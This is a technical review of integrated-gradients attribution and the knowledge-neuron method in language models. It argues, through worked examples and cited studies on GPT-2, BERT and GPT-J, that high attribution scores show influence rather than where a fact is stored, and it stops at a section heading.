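# Integrated gradients and the control-point problem: why a high attribution score does not show where a network stores information

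## Background: components, gradients and what it means to store a fact

Integrated gradients is a method for scoring how much each part of a neural network contributes to one of the network's outputs. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their answers, have applied it to the neurons inside language models. Some have concluded that a model stores a fact in the neurons that score highest for it, which they call knowledge neurons. Others dispute this conclusion. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argued from experiments on GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, that the method does not distinguish influence from storage. On this view, a neuron can score high because it is a control point, meaning that changing it strongly alters the output even though it does not hold the information that makes the answer right.

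An attribution score is the number that an attribution method gives to a part of the network for one output on one input. The claim at issue is that a high score marks a stored fact. Anyone who wants to correct a fact in a model, remove a dangerous one or confirm in an audit that it is gone needs to know which weights to change or inspect. If a high score leads them to the wrong weights, the fact could remain in the model.

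### One prompt through a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the prompt "The capital of France is", each of the five words is one token. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small.

From then on each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers work by adding to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of a layer as two additions:

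$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{here and earlier}}), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies the sum by its own matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small, and each neuron produces a single number, its activation. In this report, a component is any part of the network that we can score or remove separately, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

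After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position (the one for "is") by a matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Because of the denominator, a token's probability depends on the logits of its competitors as well as its own. Suppose only two continuations were possible, "Paris" with a logit of 2 and "not" with a logit of 3. "Paris" would have a probability of 27%. If the logit of "not" fell to 1, the probability of "Paris" would rise to 73%, even though its own logit had not changed.

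The final vector is a sum, so the logits are also a sum, apart from a normalising step. Every head and MLP therefore contributes directly to the logit of "Paris". Each also affects that logit indirectly, by changing the vector that later components take as input.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced prompts of this kind through GPT-2 Small, using 15 countries in 15 phrasings. They applied the final matrix early, to the unfinished vector at the last position, to see which tokens the network would favour if it stopped there. "France" becomes visible in layer 9 (the tenth of twelve, since numbering starts at 0). Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, do most of the copying of the country's name to the end of the prompt. Both put most of their weight on the country's position.

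The capital overtakes the country only after the MLP of layer 10, yet that MLP's output is almost unrelated to either word. Its cosine similarity, a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1, is 0.048 with the country's direction and 0.034 with the capital's. The MLP raises the capital relative to the country when both words are already present. Lv and colleagues liken this to applying a function, get_capital, to an argument that the heads have delivered.

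The last layer then partly reverses what the earlier layers did. Its heads add frequent tokens such as "and", its MLP pushes the vector towards a kind of average token, and the correct capital ends up with a probability of 5.53%. When Lv and colleagues blocked these effects, that probability rose to 25.93%. Balogh tested a prompt about France on the same model and found that "Paris" ranked only fifth.

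The country does not become readable before the capital in every model. *MicroLens* (2026) describes tests on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, using prompts that lead from a city through its country to the capital. In 77% of the prompts, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier. A memorised shortcut from city to capital would produce this result.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

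Most of a transformer's parameters sit in its MLPs, and people who look for stored facts have mostly looked there. Each neuron has two sets of weights. The input weights $k_i$ determine when it fires: the network multiplies them with the incoming vector entry by entry, adds up the products, and passes the total through a function $g$ that keeps large positive values and flattens negative ones to zero or nearly so. The output weights $v_i$ determine what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it does fire. Leaving out constant terms,

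$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The number of neurons $m$ is typically four times the width of the residual stream (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In GPT-2 Small, $m$ is 3,072 and the width is 768.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed reading this formula as a memory, in which the input weights are keys that detect patterns in the text and the output weights are values that promote likely next tokens. In one example, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours "while".

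To test the idea, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower layers, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the token that followed the fragment that most activated its key, and in the upper layers the match rate reached only 3.5%. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what we would expect from a table of facts with one entry per row.

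Their other measurements support this. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the predicted token was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time. So the key-value view describes well what a neuron does mechanically, but it is much weaker evidence that any one neuron holds any one fact.

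What would it mean, exactly, for an MLP to store facts? Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a definition. Let $k_i$ now stand for the vector of a whole question (France, say) and $v_{f(i)}$ for the vector of its right answer (Paris). A function $g_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ stores a set of facts if, for every question $i$ and every wrong answer $j$,

$$\langle g_\theta(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g_\theta(k_i), v_j \rangle$$

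The output must line up better with the right answer than with any other answer, and the margin is how much better it lines up. Inside a transformer, a margin barely above zero is not enough, because the question arrives through attention with noise.

Nothing in the definition refers to neurons. The simplest memory that satisfies it, an old design called a Hebbian memory, is a single matrix built by summing over all the facts, $W = \sum_j v_{f(j)} k_j^\top$. Feeding in question $i$ gives

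$$W k_i = v_{f(i)}\,(k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_{f(j)}\,(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from the other facts, which stays small as long as the questions have little overlap. Every entry of $W$ contains a bit of every fact, so no single entry holds Paris. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, an ordinary MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this type with a more elaborate measure of overlap. They also point out that models with one fact per neuron store fewer facts per parameter than real language models appear to. This makes one fact per neuron unlikely as a general rule, though a few neurons could still be devoted to single facts.

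### Gradients and ablation

A gradient measures local sensitivity, which is how fast an output changes when one quantity changes slightly and everything else in the input stays fixed. If raising a neuron's activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the logit of "Paris" from 5.00 to 5.03, the gradient is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

Ablation is blunter than taking a gradient. In its simplest form, it sets a component's activation to zero, runs the rest of the network as usual and records how the output changes. This change can differ from what the gradient predicts. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the "Paris" logit with respect to that activation is 3, a linear estimate predicts that zeroing the neuron will lower the logit by 6 points. The actual drop could be 1 point, or the logit could even rise, because the later layers respond nonlinearly. Ferrando and colleagues add that zero may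 itself be an unnatural value for a component, in which case the ablated network is doing something it never does on ordinary text.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks which components matter for "Paris" may want to know which components the output depends on, which carry the information that selects Paris over Berlin, or which store that information in their weights. These three questions can have different answers.

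Gradients and ablation measure how much the output depends on a component, which is not enough to show that the component stores the relevant information. In GPT-2 Small, blocking the last layer's dampening effects multiplied the probability of the right capital by almost five, so the output depends on that layer. But most of the heads involved read from the first position of the prompt. A head can only use the current position and earlier ones, so if the prompt names the country later, the first position holds the same information whether the country is France or Germany. These heads therefore affect the answer without carrying information about which capital is right.

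Carrying information is a stronger property. The layer 9 head that copies "France" to the last position is an address carrier, a component that carries what the prompt is asking about and so selects which stored answer comes out. We can test for this by copying an activation from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changes to match the first prompt. But a component can carry information without storing it. Once a component writes "Paris" into the residual stream, the stream carries "Paris" through all the layers above, whether or not those layers store any geography in their weights. If the prompt had already said that Paris is the capital of France, heads could copy the answer from the text, and the weights would not need to supply it.

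A content store is a component whose weights supply the answer itself, so changing them changes that answer specifically. The roles can overlap. Lv and colleagues found that the matrix of the layer 9 head produces some correct capitals even when its input is only the starting vector of a country. That head carries the address and also seems to hold a little of the content, although it isn't part of an MLP.

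Attribution scores cannot directly show where a network stores a fact, because they measure the effect of activations on one input. A neuron's score on the France prompt reflects its activation on that prompt and the effect of that activation on one answer. The neuron's weights are the same on every prompt, including one about Germany or a soup recipe, and whether they store a set of facts depends on what they do across all the questions in the set.

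There is evidence that the gap matters in practice. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact they used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name, restores some of the original activations and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to install a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and the tracing result added about 0.1 percentage points. Edits succeeded at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little. This counts against using traces to choose where to edit, and equally against treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored at that layer, since edits at many different layers can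 apparently overwrite the same answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared two ways of choosing what to edit in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first, they ranked components by their effect on the output. In the second, they identified the lookup layers, where the fact first gets attached to its subject. For athletes and their sports, they did this by training simple classifiers on each layer's activations and choosing the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question was asked in multiple-choice form, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and checked whether the other half returned. Edits guided by effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model without localisation. None of the output-based rankings used integrated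 gradients on single neurons, so the comparison bears on knowledge neurons only indirectly.

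## How integrated gradients scores a component

Integrated gradients (IG) began as a way of scoring a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to repair a fault in the plain gradient, which can be zero for an input that the output plainly depends on. Their example is a network with one input:

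$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so $f$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, because a small change in $x$ has no effect on the output. A score based on the local gradient therefore gives a saturated input no credit, even though changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

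IG compares the actual input with a baseline and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, such as the probability of "Paris", $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $i$ is the index of the input being scored. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point on the line moves from the baseline to the actual input. At each point, $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the gradient with respect to input $i$. The integral averages this gradient over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance input $i$ moves.

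With a baseline of 0, the line in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Five evenly spaced points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. *Neuron Attribution*, part of the documentation for the attribution software library Captum, lists a default of 50 steps with Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses the points and their weights to be more accurate on smooth functions.

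Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the output, and taking more steps if they don't. This check is useful, but it only covers the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

### The axioms, and whether they single out one method

How would we know that an attribution method is any good? Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't find an experiment that told a bad method apart from a badly behaved network. If we scramble the top-scoring pixels and the output drops, for example, the scores may have been right, or the network may just be reacting to an image unlike anything in its training. So they wrote down properties that a method ought to have, which they call axioms:

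- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the example above.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal design.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline.
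- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Dummy:** an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate of $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output on one side and the sum of the IG scores on the other:

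$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The 2017 paper also claimed that IG is in a sense the only reasonable choice. IG is a path method, meaning it integrates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The paper claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only path that respects symmetry.

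Both steps were faulty. For the first, Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a theorem by Friedman (2004) about sharing a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that Friedman assumes costs never fall when demand rises and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when an input increases, so the theorem does not apply.

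They also gave a counterexample, a path that doubles back on itself. In a simple case, the function is $F = x_1 x_2$. The path starts at $(0,0)$ and travels round the unit square, raising $x_1$, raising $x_2$, lowering $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$. It then raises $x_1$ again, followed by $x_2$, to finish at $(1,1)$. The integral gives −1 to $x_1$ and +2 to $x_2$. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But raising $x_1$ never lowers $F$ anywhere on the square, so its score should not be negative.

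Lundstrom and colleagues therefore added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when no move from the baseline towards the input ever lowers the output. With it, the only methods left are averages over paths that never double back. Lerma and Lucas (2021) had shown that symmetry alone does not force the path to be straight, so many methods still remain. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) also required that scores stay the same when we measure an input in different units or from a different zero point. Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, only IG then qualifies. They give three other sets of axioms that lead to the same result.

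The uniqueness claim therefore holds only if one accepts the extra axioms, and there are reasonable alternatives. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. The two methods disagree on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input ½ because the output rises only once both have been switched. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

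IG can also be unstable. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, it gives all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1, 0.99)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(0.99, 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ it is undefined, because the gradient does not exist anywhere on the line. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions on which IG can be this sensitive to tiny changes in the input.

None of the axioms concerns stored information. They are only rules for dividing up a change in the output.

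### Choosing the baseline

Every IG score is relative to a baseline, and the axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one that gives an output near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image. For text, they set all the word vectors to zero. No real text produces this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

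Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, any input that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, however much the output depends on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. With a black baseline, the bird's black pixels always score zero. Some researchers average the scores from a black and a white baseline, and others use real training images as baselines.

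For neurons, the choice of baseline determines whether the score includes a constant contribution. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.1 over all kinds of text and is 2.0 on the France prompt, and each unit of activation adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". With a baseline of zero, the neuron's score is +6. With its average as the baseline, the score is −0.3. The score of +6 reflects something the neuron does on every prompt, so it is weak evidence that the neuron has anything to do with France. The score of −0.3 leaves out this constant part, which the output may well depend on.

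A component's baseline also may not be neutral for the network as a whole. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises this problem for attention, where the other heads and the residual stream stay active while one component is held at its reference value. Similarly, when all the neurons in an MLP layer are set to zero, the residual stream still carries what the earlier layers and the heads have written, which may include the answer. The scores then divide up what this layer changes, given what the rest of the network has already done.

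### Two paths for a neuron

Nothing in the formula requires $x$ to be the network's original input. We can take the activations of a hidden layer as $x$ and treat the rest of the network as $F$. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) did this for attention weights and used the scores to decide which heads to prune. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, name that work as the inspiration for their own method, which scores MLP neurons in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Their score for a neuron with actual activation $\bar{w}$ is

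$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

where $P(\hat{w})$ is the probability of the correct answer when they fix that one neuron at the value $\hat{w}$. As written, a single neuron moves from zero to its actual value while the other neurons in its layer keep theirs. But then the integral is of a kind that we can solve outright. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

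$$\text{Attr}(w) = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The right-hand side is the probability with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron set to zero, so the score equals the effect of zero-ablation. This equality is exact and does not require the network to be linear. Computing 20 gradients along the path only estimates this difference, which one extra run of the network would give exactly.

The score also gives little information about how a neuron affects an answer. In the two-word example from the background section, a neuron that lowered the logit of "not" from 3 to 1 would get a score of 0.46 for "Paris", even though it adds nothing to the logit of "Paris".

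The alternative is to scale a whole layer together, so that all its neurons rise from zero to their actual values at the same rate. This is ordinary IG with the layer as its input, so completeness holds, meaning that the neurons' scores add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer. But a neuron's score need not equal the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, and can even have the opposite sign.

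Consider a layer with two neurons, $a$ and $b$, both with an activation of 1, and an output of

$$f(a, b) = a - 1.5\,ab$$

With both neurons on, the output is −0.5. With both at zero, it is 0. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - 1.5b$, and with respect to $b$ it is $-1.5a$. On the joint path both activations equal $\alpha$, so

$$\text{IG}_a = \int_0^1 (1 - 1.5\alpha)\, d\alpha = +0.25, \qquad \text{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (-1.5\alpha)\, d\alpha = -0.75$$

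The two scores add up to −0.5, as they should. Neuron $a$ has a positive score, which means it is credited with increasing the output. But setting $a$ to zero while leaving $b$ at 1 raises the output from −0.5 to 0.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, moving one neuron at a time (same as zero-ablation) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| IG, scaling both neurons together | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
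| Gradient × activation at the actual values | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The score is positive because of the early part of the path. Raising $a$ raises the output when $b$ is below ⅔ and lowers it when $b$ is above ⅔, and the increases outweigh the decreases in the average. On this prompt, however, the network operates at the end of the path, where $b$ is 1. The score of +0.25 is halfway between the effect of $a$ when $b$ is off (+1) and its effect when $b$ is on (−0.5). This is a fair way to split the credit between two neurons that we switch on together, but it is the wrong number for predicting what happens when we remove $a$ from the working network.

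The equation for knowledge neurons moves one neuron at a time, but the running time suggests that the published results probably came from the joint path. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts, using 20 steps. Their BERT model has 36,864 MLP neurons (12 layers of 3,072), so moving each one separately would take about 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, or roughly half a million per second, which is implausibly fast for a network of this size. Scaling one whole layer at a time would take only 2,160 per fact. The running time doesn't prove that they used the joint path, however.

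Dai and colleagues later tested their top-scoring neurons by setting them to zero and measuring how the probability of the right answer changed. If they moved neurons one at a time when computing the scores, they had already selected the neurons for this effect, and the test mostly repeats the selection. If they scaled whole layers, the scores could have failed the test, so passing it is stronger evidence.

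### Why anyone would scale a whole layer

One reason to use integrated gradients is that it takes less computation than ablating components one at a time. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons in a layer. For GPT-2 Small, 20 steps in each of 12 layers take 240 gradient computations per prompt, whereas ablating every MLP neuron separately takes 36,864 runs. *Attribution Patching* describes an approximation that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

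The other, more principled reason concerns coordinates. We could describe a layer's activation vector using a different set of axes without changing what the network computes, as long as we rewrote the next step to match. Suppose we turn the axes so that one of them points along the activation vector for this prompt. The vector is then zero along every other axis. It seems reasonable to ask that the axis along the vector get the whole score and the others nothing.

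IG with a zero baseline meets this demand, because the straight line never leaves that direction. A path that bends does leave it, and can hand credit to directions in which the layer isn't active at all. If we add this demand to the earlier axioms, only the straight path remains. (The argument takes its first step from Friedman's theorem, so it needs Lundstrom and colleagues' extra axiom as well.)

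This is a good argument for the residual stream, where no set of axes is obviously special. It is weaker for MLP neurons, since the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. The argument also makes it harder to find a fact in a neuron. On a single prompt, the whole score goes to one direction, the activation vector itself, and how that score divides among neurons depends on the axes we use. To find structure that the network reuses, we would have to compare many prompts.

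Completeness also has a drawback. For the scores to add up to the right total, IG has to count gradients near the baseline, where the layer's activations are close to zero and the network is in a state that ordinary text may never produce. In the example with $a$ and $b$, those gradients made the score of $a$ positive. Someone who only cares about how the network behaves on real text could reasonably decide that completeness isn't worth including them.

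### Conductance

There is a third path, in which the network itself determines how the neurons move. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the baseline at the network's input and ask how much of the IG score flows through a given hidden neuron $y$. They call this its conductance:

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

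The product inside the integral is the chain rule. It multiplies the effect of input $i$ on the neuron by the effect of the neuron on the output, and the sum then collects the contributions of all the inputs. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

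Conductance is a path method on the hidden layer. As the input moves in a straight line from its baseline, the neurons' activations follow a curve determined by the earlier layers, and conductance integrates gradients along that curve. The scores for a layer add up to the change in output between the baseline input and the actual one. Shrikumar and colleagues call their faster version Neuron Integrated Gradients. Captum uses the same name for a different method, which explains a neuron's activation in terms of the inputs.

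Dhamdhere and colleagues designed conductance to avoid errors in simpler scores. Gradient times activation gives 0 in the saturated example at the start of this section. It can also be too large. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, gradient times activation is 1.1, although the output is only 0.1. Another score, internal influence, averages the gradient but leaves out how far the neuron moves. If a neuron goes from 0 to −1 and the output copies it, the output falls by 1. Conductance gives −1 in this case, but internal influence gives +1.

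Dhamdhere and colleagues then tested the scores on Inception, an image-recognition network, using 100 images. They scored filters, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image, and compared the scores with the effect of ablating one filter at a time. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for plain activation. Gradient times activation, a simpler score than conductance, predicted the effect of ablation best, with a correlation of 0.92. They rightly say that the test favours it, because removing one filter is much like taking a large gradient step.

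On average, ablating the 3.7 filters with the highest conductance, out of 5,484, was enough to change the network's answer. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the scores on groups of neurons. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the average error was 457.9 with 10 integration steps and 458.5 with 100, so it didn't come from using too few steps. The error comes from the path, since completeness applies to a whole layer but not to part of one.

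In the second layer, Neuron Integrated Gradients had an error of 255.5. Gradient times the change in activation, which needs no path, had an error of 255.3. DeepLIFT, which compares the two end states directly, had an error of 145.7, but it violates implementation invariance. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the simple gradient score may not do as well elsewhere because of saturation.

One experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues bears on what information filters carry, not only on how much the network depends on them. They averaged each filter's score over the images of a class, picked the highest-scoring filters, and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone to tell five classes apart. With five filters chosen by conductance, accuracy averaged 69% over four such tasks, compared with 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for plain activation. High-scoring filters therefore carried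 information about what was in the image, at least when the scores came from many images of the same class. The experiment does not show whether the filters' own weights distinguish the classes.

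## Knowledge neurons: the step from a high score to a stored fact

To find the knowledge neurons for a fact, Dai and colleagues write the fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. They turn this into a prompt with a blank ("The capital of Ireland is ___"). If BERT fills in the blank correctly, they count it as knowing the fact and then score its neurons.

Researchers still use the knowledge-neuron procedure. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, describes a way to reduce social bias in language models by using the procedure to find neurons and then strengthening them.

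### The procedure

For each fact, Dai and colleagues go through four steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with 8.63 phrasings per relation on average.
2. For each prompt, compute the IG score of every MLP neuron at the position of the blank, using a baseline of zero and 20 integration steps.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
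4. Keep only the neurons that survive step 3 on a large enough share of the prompts. This share starts at 70% for each relation and moves in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons per fact lies between 2 and 5.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, on the assumption that these will differ from one phrasing to the next. It also largely determines how many neurons remain. Dai and colleagues report an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT, but they had adjusted the threshold until the average fell in that range. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the initial threshold of 70%, the average ranged from 0.2 neurons for one relation to 10.5 for another.

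### The results on BERT

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation in place of its IG score.

| | Neurons chosen by IG | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability of the right answer after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
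| Change in probability of the right answer after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative, so a 29.03% fall would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. Most of the neurons selected using IG were in BERT's top layers.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the neurons respond to ordinary text. They collected web pages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact and blanked out the answer. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject and −0.018 on random texts. For Ireland and Dublin, the highest activation, 6.36, came from a text that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland". One of the lowest, −0.30, came from a text that recommended the "Dublin experience" to visitors.

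This shows that the neurons respond to more than the two names. But a neuron that responds to any mention of a capital city would behave the same way, and Dai and colleagues did not include texts about other capitals, such as Berlin, to rule this out. They also chose the blanked-out words in the control texts at random, so a neuron that is active whenever the missing word is a place name could have produced the same result.

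Finally, they tried to edit facts that BERT knew, choosing ten per relation and a false answer for each. They excluded neurons shared by 10% or more of the relation's facts. They then subtracted the old answer's vector from the remaining neurons' output weights and added eight times the false answer's vector. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the false answer came first in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never put the false answer first.

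"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also describes an attempt to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of the 20 neurons that came up most often for each. It measures the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Erasing occupations raised their perplexity from 2,279 to 5,202, and that of other relations only from 120.1 to 125.3. However, a perplexity of 2,279 means that BERT was mostly guessing before the erasure. Citizenship is a better test because its perplexity started at 28.0. It rose 37%, to 38.3, compared with 4% for other relations.

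### The inference, premise by premise

Dai and colleagues chose their words with some care. They say that knowledge neurons "express" a fact, and they treat storage in the MLPs as a hypothesis. But they also present their results as evidence about how transformers store knowledge. To get from a high score to a stored fact, one needs something like these premises:

1. A neuron with a high score has a large effect on the probability of the right answer.
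2. The effect belongs to the fact, so the neuron matters however we word the question.
3. The effect is confined to that fact, so changing the neuron leaves other facts alone.
4. A neuron that meets all these conditions stores the fact in its weights.

Experiments can test premises 1 to 3 fairly directly. Premise 4 links a pattern of effects to what the weights contain, and it could be false even if the others were true.

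### Effect on the answer

In BERT, the high-scoring neurons had a large effect on average. But Dai and colleagues didn't zero random neurons for comparison, and the neurons they chose by activation were a weak baseline. Those neurons had an average activation above 2.2 even on random text, so they probably had little to do with any particular fact.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control on GPT-J in *Capability Localization*. Doubling the selected neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of samples, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered it in 72.4% of samples, less often than the 82.6% for random neurons. These figures don't measure the size of the changes, which may have been much smaller for random neurons. Even so, zeroing the selected neurons raised the probability in 27.4% of samples, which we would not expect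 if they stored the answer. A score that equals the effect of zeroing one neuron still doesn't predict the effect of zeroing several together. Balogh's replication on GPT-2, which a later section examines, found that zeroing the top-scoring neurons raised the probability on average.

A neuron can also have a consistent effect that rarely determines the answer. Niu and colleagues applied the procedure to grammar, where BERT has to choose between "those" and "that" in a sentence like "Carl cures ___ horses". They put each of 283 combinations of a determiner (this, that, these or those) and a noun into 1,000 sentences. For every combination with "these" or "those", the procedure selected the same neuron in layer 9. It selected a neuron in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that".

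Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words generally, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search. But suppressing the selected neurons usually did not change BERT's choice. In this test, BERT still chose the grammatical form 94.8% of the time, down from 100%, and the drop was smaller in three similar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite measurements by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

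Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final output. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the neurons store anything. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) describes facts that any one of several separate subsets of knowledge neurons can express on its own. Zeroing one subset would then change little, even if that subset stored the fact.

### The same fact in other words

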